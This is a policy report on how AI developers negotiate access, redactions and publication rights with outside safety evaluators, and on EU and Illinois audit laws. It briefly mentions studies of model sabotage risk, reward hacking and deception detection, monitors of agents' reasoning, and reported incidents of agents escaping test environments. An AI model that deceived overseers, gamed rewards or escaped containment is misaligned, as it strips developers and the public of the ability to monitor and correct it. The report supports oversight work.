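On 29 September, five days after Politico's report, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns private evaluators more than government ones. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had accepted government testing in May, so it apparently did not object to all outside scrutiny.

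The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company is to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company repairs any faults;
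3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal and outside reviewers.

The third commitment gives evaluators a little more bargaining power. A company that has promised to use an evaluator cannot refuse them all without breaking its word, but it can still reject any whose terms it dislikes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither names a common auditor nor sets a method of testing. The evaluator checks the company's controls and reports to the board. The quoted commitments do not guarantee a minimum depth of access, a minimum testing time or a right to publish, so evaluators still have to negotiate for all three.

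The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that openly ignored it would presumably suffer some embarrassment. That might push a company to hire an outside evaluator, since outsiders would eventually notice if it had none, but is much less likely to stop it from choosing an undemanding one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as little more than pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

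The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It is uncertain how seriously developers should take this. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. But the task force of that name, which he announced on 4 October, said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Its members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. El Cronista found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

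Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and said it had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). The task force's report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. A developer that expects the report to recommend compulsory audits has a reason to agree terms with an evaluator now, while it can still choose its evaluator and help set the precedent. It has less reason to hurry if it expects Trump to reject any such recommendation.

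## Contracts with independent evaluators

The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to use outside evaluators, but each still has to agree terms with them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay of 12 September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI companies alongside staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The hardest question since then has been what these evaluators may publish, because those who can read a company's internal documents will learn things its rivals would like to know.

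### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began sharing confidential safety reports with METR in 2025. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose, and published it with a review by METR.

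METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR read the unredacted report, an internal review and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its verdict would depend on, then followed up with written questions and interviews with key employees. It asked, for example, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

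Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions under four headings:

1. scope, meaning what kind of information Anthropic removed and how much;
2. justification, meaning whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
3. balance, meaning whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency;
4. materiality, meaning whether any missing passage bore on METR's own disagreements with the report.

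METR approved of the redactions. They were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest was intact. The only redacted facts that mattered to METR's assessment were how much more computing power Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that these should stay secret. At its suggestion, Anthropic said in the public report that it had shared them with METR. Readers therefore know that an outsider has seen these facts and accepts the conclusion.

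METR's review also improved the report. A draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had already dealt with some of the objections.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted all five redactions, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. It also had a minor objection to the reason given for another, preferring "public safety and operational security" to "public safety". Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some answers led METR to soften or drop objections. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have made those answers public.

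A developer can therefore hide a fact by leaving it out of the draft, which gives the evaluator no redaction to judge. METR's next review came close to this situation. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask for comments on specific redactions, yet the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

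Anthropic kept working with METR after this criticism, and by autumn had given it more access than before. This offers some reassurance to evaluators who fear that a developer will stop working with them after an unfavourable verdict. Developers worry about leaks. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which restricts information even within METR. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later, in a second incident, probed its public-facing systems. It believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

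### A pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

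The researchers accepted much weaker rights to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not disclose those redactions independently, although they could in some earlier evaluations, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing. The two nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future.

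They also investigated that summer's breach of Hugging Face, and their experience suggests that a contract covers only part of a developer's influence. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their judgement about what to write and redact. OpenAI was also flexible. It first offered two days on site but eventually allowed six, and it supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the researchers noticed gaps.

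### The talks over publication

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. In private, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

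Both people said that the companies were still demanding strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, according to one person familiar with them. Anthropic told Reuters that it was not seeking control over publication in all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports, and said that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

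Reuters does not explain the shift. Evaluators had strengthened their bargaining position in September by publishing a letter setting out minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If every respected evaluator refuses a term, a developer can't obtain it by threatening to hire another evaluator. But the letter isn't binding, and an evaluator short of work might still accept less. Both companies had also made public promises that strict editorial control would have broken, and these may have mattered more than the letter.

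On 14 October METR set out its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication. According to Mother Jones, METR argued that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This would include the models' training code.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

During the talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October, about a week after the dismissals, he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had not explained what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him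 as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job". He thought the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three dismissed researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They feared that their dismissals would frighten former colleagues into silence, and that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to distance itself from METR.

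OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the full statement. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter that developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

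The accounts all report that OpenAI objected to how the researchers handled information, but they differ on whether the researchers broke a rule and whether this objection was OpenAI's real motive. Outsiders can't settle either point without the messages in question. Whoever is right, the dispute could make the same formal access less informative for evaluators, because an engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed after talking to METR may say as little as possible in an interview. Written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would protect honest employees and help OpenAI prove real breaches.

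### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic announced its contract with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly describe and dispute as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

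Press reports differ on how the contract treats customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. NDTV, which carried a Reuters story, reports that METR cannot access any of the three. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier Reuters story, lists them as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because METR can judge how a missing passage affects its conclusions only if it has read that passage. The contract may withhold this material in general and also let Anthropic redact any that METR comes across.

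METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. The middle tier offers less information but similar rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier and so needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

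The lowest tier works like a probation period. A new evaluator can show that it keeps secrets and understands what it reads before Anthropic trusts it with more, as METR did over a year of reviews. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to be gentle in its first report. Anthropic could reduce this temptation by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and basing them on security and competence.

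In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is due to evaluate models, carry out adversarial testing and assess whether models behave as intended. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report, and the arrangement was still at an early stage in mid-October. Accenture has many other commercial interests, so readers will want to know what business it does with Anthropic before they rely on Faculty's findings.

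Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, he said, have whole teams of inspectors and decades of established procedure. Krell sells security services and gave no estimate of how many people would be enough. But he is right that six people can't read everything, and what they miss will depend on what they choose to read.

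### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the Accord.

Apollo Research is to place six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for the summer pilot. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine material including code, datasets, results from training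 runs and partly trained versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo has also agreed to publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for evidence in the records. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

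METR's agreement concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. According to the OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes, the parties "intend" for METR to look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and to set its own priorities within that run. They have agreed only provisionally on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

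Transluce is studying whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Its agreement with OpenAI is the most fully described, because Transluce published a long account of it. Transluce's staff can request more access during the study, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

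Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The two tables compare the agreements, including the summer pilot. "Undisclosed" means that the term does not appear to be public.

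| Agreement | Duration | Staff | Access | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | 3 weeks | 2 | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff |
| METR at Anthropic | Undisclosed | 6 | Systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One chapter of a risk report; the rest undisclosed | Undisclosed |
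| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months; start date undisclosed | 6 | Code, data, training results and partly trained models, within agreed claims, models and periods | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
| METR at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partly trained models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Undisclosed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | Number undisclosed; OpenAI approves each person | Several models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Approved researchers only, according to Mother Jones |
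| Goodfire at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Model internals during training | Undisclosed |

| Agreement | Redactions | Attestation | Meta-transparency | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Undisclosed | No independent right to disclose redactions | No payment to METR; Redwood's terms undisclosed |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories; no veto over findings | Undisclosed | METR can describe limits on access and dispute redactions | No payment to METR |
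| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Required for what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations | Undisclosed |
| METR at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No payment to METR |
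| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Undisclosed | Transluce can report refused requests and any restriction that meaningfully affected its conclusions | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The entries for METR's funding are based on its general policy. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but companies give it free access to models and the tokens to run them. It can afford this because donors support it, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. An evaluator without such donors might have to ask the developer for money. The discussion of designs that could make agreement easier returns to the question of who should pay.

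### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say these agreements fall well short of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Even Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

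Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who can search them may discover problems missing from selected documents, which mostly cover problems that OpenAI already knows are relevant. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI has a say over the assessors' staff in many cases. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed.

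OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

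The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and thezvi points out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the weaker Accord but not Altman's pledge. The access is still useful, because evaluators can learn things from training records and partly trained models that no test of a finished product could show. Outside evaluators have rarely seen either. The restriction on interviews seems harder to justify, particularly after the dismissals. OpenAI could protect its secrets by telling employees which subjects to avoid, without knowing whom the evaluators meet.

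The gap between the two companies may partly reflect trust. Anthropic had been through a year of reviews when it gave METR this access, and it offers newcomers far less. OpenAI also knew METR, but had just dismissed an employee who says he was fired over his dealings with it. OpenAI has also divided the work between four organisations, which brings in more kinds of expertise but means each sees less of the whole.

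### What evaluators had published by December

None of the agreements for embedded evaluators appears to have led to a published report by early December. Transluce was due to start then, so its six weeks will end around mid-January 2027. It plans to follow with a fuller assessment early in the year. Apollo plans two reports but has not said when it will begin.

METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November, which Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded scheme. METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data supplied over about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI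 in its own research.

Anthropic let METR publish this just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is evidence that METR could reach an awkward conclusion without Anthropic vetoing it. The evidence would be stronger if the conclusion had been unwelcome, but Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said he agreed with much of it, and Amodei was already calling for the industry to slow down.

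The redactions in the November review were much more serious than those in earlier reviews. In March, the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. In November, some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing, but readers still had to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed.

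McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk that concerned METR. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge how much each consideration mattered without seeing the redacted passages.

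### Which concessions were cheap

The evaluators accepted minor restrictions that greatly reassured the developers. Working on a company laptop, for example, is inconvenient but makes copying secrets much harder. Suppose an evaluator values access at 10 and the developer values the harm from granting it, mostly the risk of a leak, at 12. No deal is possible. If company devices and supervised visits reduce the harm to 7 and the value to 9, a deal creates a surplus of 2. Supervision becomes a serious drawback for the evaluator when the supervisor also sits in on interviews, because employees will then say less.

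An evaluator also usually loses little by agreeing to exclude details of model architecture. METR's 2025 review suggests how to handle the exceptions. The amount of computing behind Opus 4 mattered to its verdict, and a public statement that METR had seen the estimate gave readers some of the benefit of the estimate with almost no harm to Anthropic.

Of the concessions developers made, the right to comment on redactions probably offered the most value relative to what they gave up. An evaluator's comments can expose a developer that hides bad results, but do little harm to one that redacts only real secrets. OpenAI withheld this right in the summer pilot and granted it to Apollo and Transluce in November. OpenAI also gave up little by promising Apollo not to redact findings simply because they are unfavourable. That promise is worth less by itself, since an unfavourable finding will often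 contain something confidential that OpenAI can cite as the reason for redacting it. It is more useful alongside Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

OpenAI also conceded little by letting Transluce send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members presumably have access to company secrets already. Reporting to the committee matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce can't publish anything about them. The committee can act on unpublished warnings, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has.

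Attestation is a more even trade. Apollo gives up the freedom to publish what employees tell it, and OpenAI gains a chance to correct a mistaken or careless remark. In return, OpenAI has to confirm an accurate statement or let Apollo report its refusal. But the procedure could expose employees. If only two engineers knew that a monitor was off, OpenAI could narrow the source to those two when Apollo asked it to confirm the fact. Apollo can protect employees by first looking for the same fact in the records, which is easier if it can search more of them.

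METR is embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so the companies either dropped the proposed ban on working for two developers at once or apply it only to individuals. A ban on whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between the two companies, and the one it left would have lost one of the few evaluators with experience of this work. Separate teams protect secrets nearly as well as a ban would, provided that METR has enough qualified people to staff them.

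## Access and audits required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to let in the evaluators who now work inside them, but laws are beginning to remove some of that choice. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to open a model for inspection, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers and evaluators still have plenty to negotiate, but a developer can no longer lawfully refuse everyone.

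### How a right to access changes the bargaining

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and each side knows what the other wants, the parties will reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right. Under these conditions, the right determines who pays, but not whether an evaluation takes place. If an evaluation is worth 10 to the agency and costs the developer 6, it goes ahead in either case. The agency pays between 6 and 10 if the developer may refuse, and nothing if the developer may not. If the evaluation is worth only 4 to the agency, a developer that may refuse will do so, and one that may not will pay the agency between 4 and 6 to forgo it.

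With private valuations, the right can also determine whether the parties reach a deal. The earlier example of two partners who jointly own an asset comes from a 1987 paper by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer. Suppose the partners own shares of *r* and 1 − *r*, and their valuations are again evenly spread from 0 to 1. Giving the asset to whoever values it more creates an average gain of 1/6. To keep both partners honest, a procedure must let them gain at least

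1/12 + (*r* − 1/2)²

between them. If one partner owns everything, this comes to 1/3, twice what the transfer creates, which is the same shortfall as between an ordinary buyer and seller. If each owns half, honesty requires only 1/12, so there is money to spare. The requirement reaches 1/6 when the larger share is about 79%, which is why an efficient transfer can't be guaranteed beyond that point.

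A legal default of moderate access resembles shared ownership only loosely, because the theorem relies on cash payments and a public inspector can't sell its access rights. Taking money to cancel an inspection would be bribery, so the inspector can offer only concessions such as a narrower scope or a later date.

When the parties can't exchange money, the outcome depends heavily on whether the law requires access or lets the developer refuse. Suppose an inspection's value to the public is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and its cost to the developer anywhere from 0 to 1. A law that requires every inspection produces an average surplus of 0.5. An official who knew both figures and skipped the inspections that cost more than they were worth would raise this only to 0.58. If the developer can refuse and gets nothing in return for agreeing, no inspections take place and the surplus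 is zero. But if the ranges were swapped, requiring every inspection would lose 0.5 on average. The case for a legal right therefore depends on whether access is usually worth more than it costs, which nobody has measured.

### The European Commission's power to inspect

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU and places extra duties on those whose models pose a systemic risk. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel alerts it to a systemic risk.

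*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for everything that the developer's own employees can use, which on paper exceeds what any evaluator is known to have negotiated. An order for access must set a deadline and can specify a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, which prevents the developer from seeing the questions and training its next model to answer them.

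Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which gives a developer grounds to argue for giving less. The Commission chooses any outside experts who do the testing, and the developer can object to its choices but can't veto them. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so the evaluators who know most about frontier models may find it hardest to qualify.

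The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $65 billion, 3% is $1.95 billion. Delaying a release by 20 business days would cost it about $250 million. If it could avoid the delay by refusing access, refusal would pay only if the chance of a maximum fine were below about 13%. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach.

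These powers greatly improved the Commission's fallback in negotiations. In May 2026 it still depended on developers to offer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered it Mythos after four or five meetings. The EU eventually got access, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), which appeared about five weeks after the powers took effect. The timing suggests that the powers helped, but Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency before August, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

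The 40 people in that headline can't inspect every frontier model in depth. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission describes informal technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. A developer in such a dialogue may offer more than it would have before August, but how much more depends on whether it thinks the Commission has the staff and the will to issue an order.

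### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

Private evaluators share the Commission's right to inspect only if the Commission appoints them. Otherwise they have to rely on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, and to give them appropriate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define "appropriate". Benchmarks such as "best practice" depend on what developers and evaluators already do, so each generous contract makes it harder for other signatories to defend a meagre one. A run of meagre contracts would make it easier.

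Under the code's two main exceptions, a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it could weaken their bargaining position. If every qualified evaluator turned down a developer's poor terms, the developer might claim that its search had failed. The Commission could prevent this by asking what terms the developer had offered.

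Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has called the use of external experts an obligation under the AI Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This goes further than the Act's wording, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test them but doesn't say outsiders must do it. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough, though it would have to persuade the Commission.

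### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, less than four weeks after receiving them. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two groups. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other, on safety and security, went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models.

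The safety questions covered independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. They also covered the access developers give to external evaluators, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The answers could give the Commission a confidential comparison of the terms different developers offer, which no single evaluator has. The Commission could use it to decide what counts as best practice under the code.

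Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that every company had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but Virkkunen said these did not give a full picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

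Her remark points to a weakness of any right to information, since a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, and the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. In late November the Commission was still gathering information, and there appear to be no reports that it has yet ordered access to a model.

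### Illinois and the other American laws

Illinois passed the first American law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an auditor annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

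The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its requirement to publish and follow a safety framework. The developer writes this framework, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. An auditor could find that the developer has complied without judging whether its models are safe.

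The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The law doesn't specify whether these materials include the model itself, let alone its weights. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid copying documents or taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as possible without revealing the protected information. METR's contract with Anthropic allows METR to dispute redactions in public, but the law gives auditors no express right to do so. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted version.

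Illinois's penalties are also much weaker than the EU's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations, and only the attorney general can enforce them. An audit could easily cost more than that. A large developer would probably comply anyway, because customers and investors would notice if it openly broke the law, but the fine gives it little reason to grant an auditor more than the minimum access.

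Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Otherwise, the Illinois, California and New York laws are fairly similar, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
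| Independent audit | Annual; the developer chooses and pays | Not required | Not required |
| What the developer must publish about outside assessment | Redacted audit report, summary, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | How it uses outside assessors | How it uses outside assessors |
| Private lawsuits | Barred | Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Barred |

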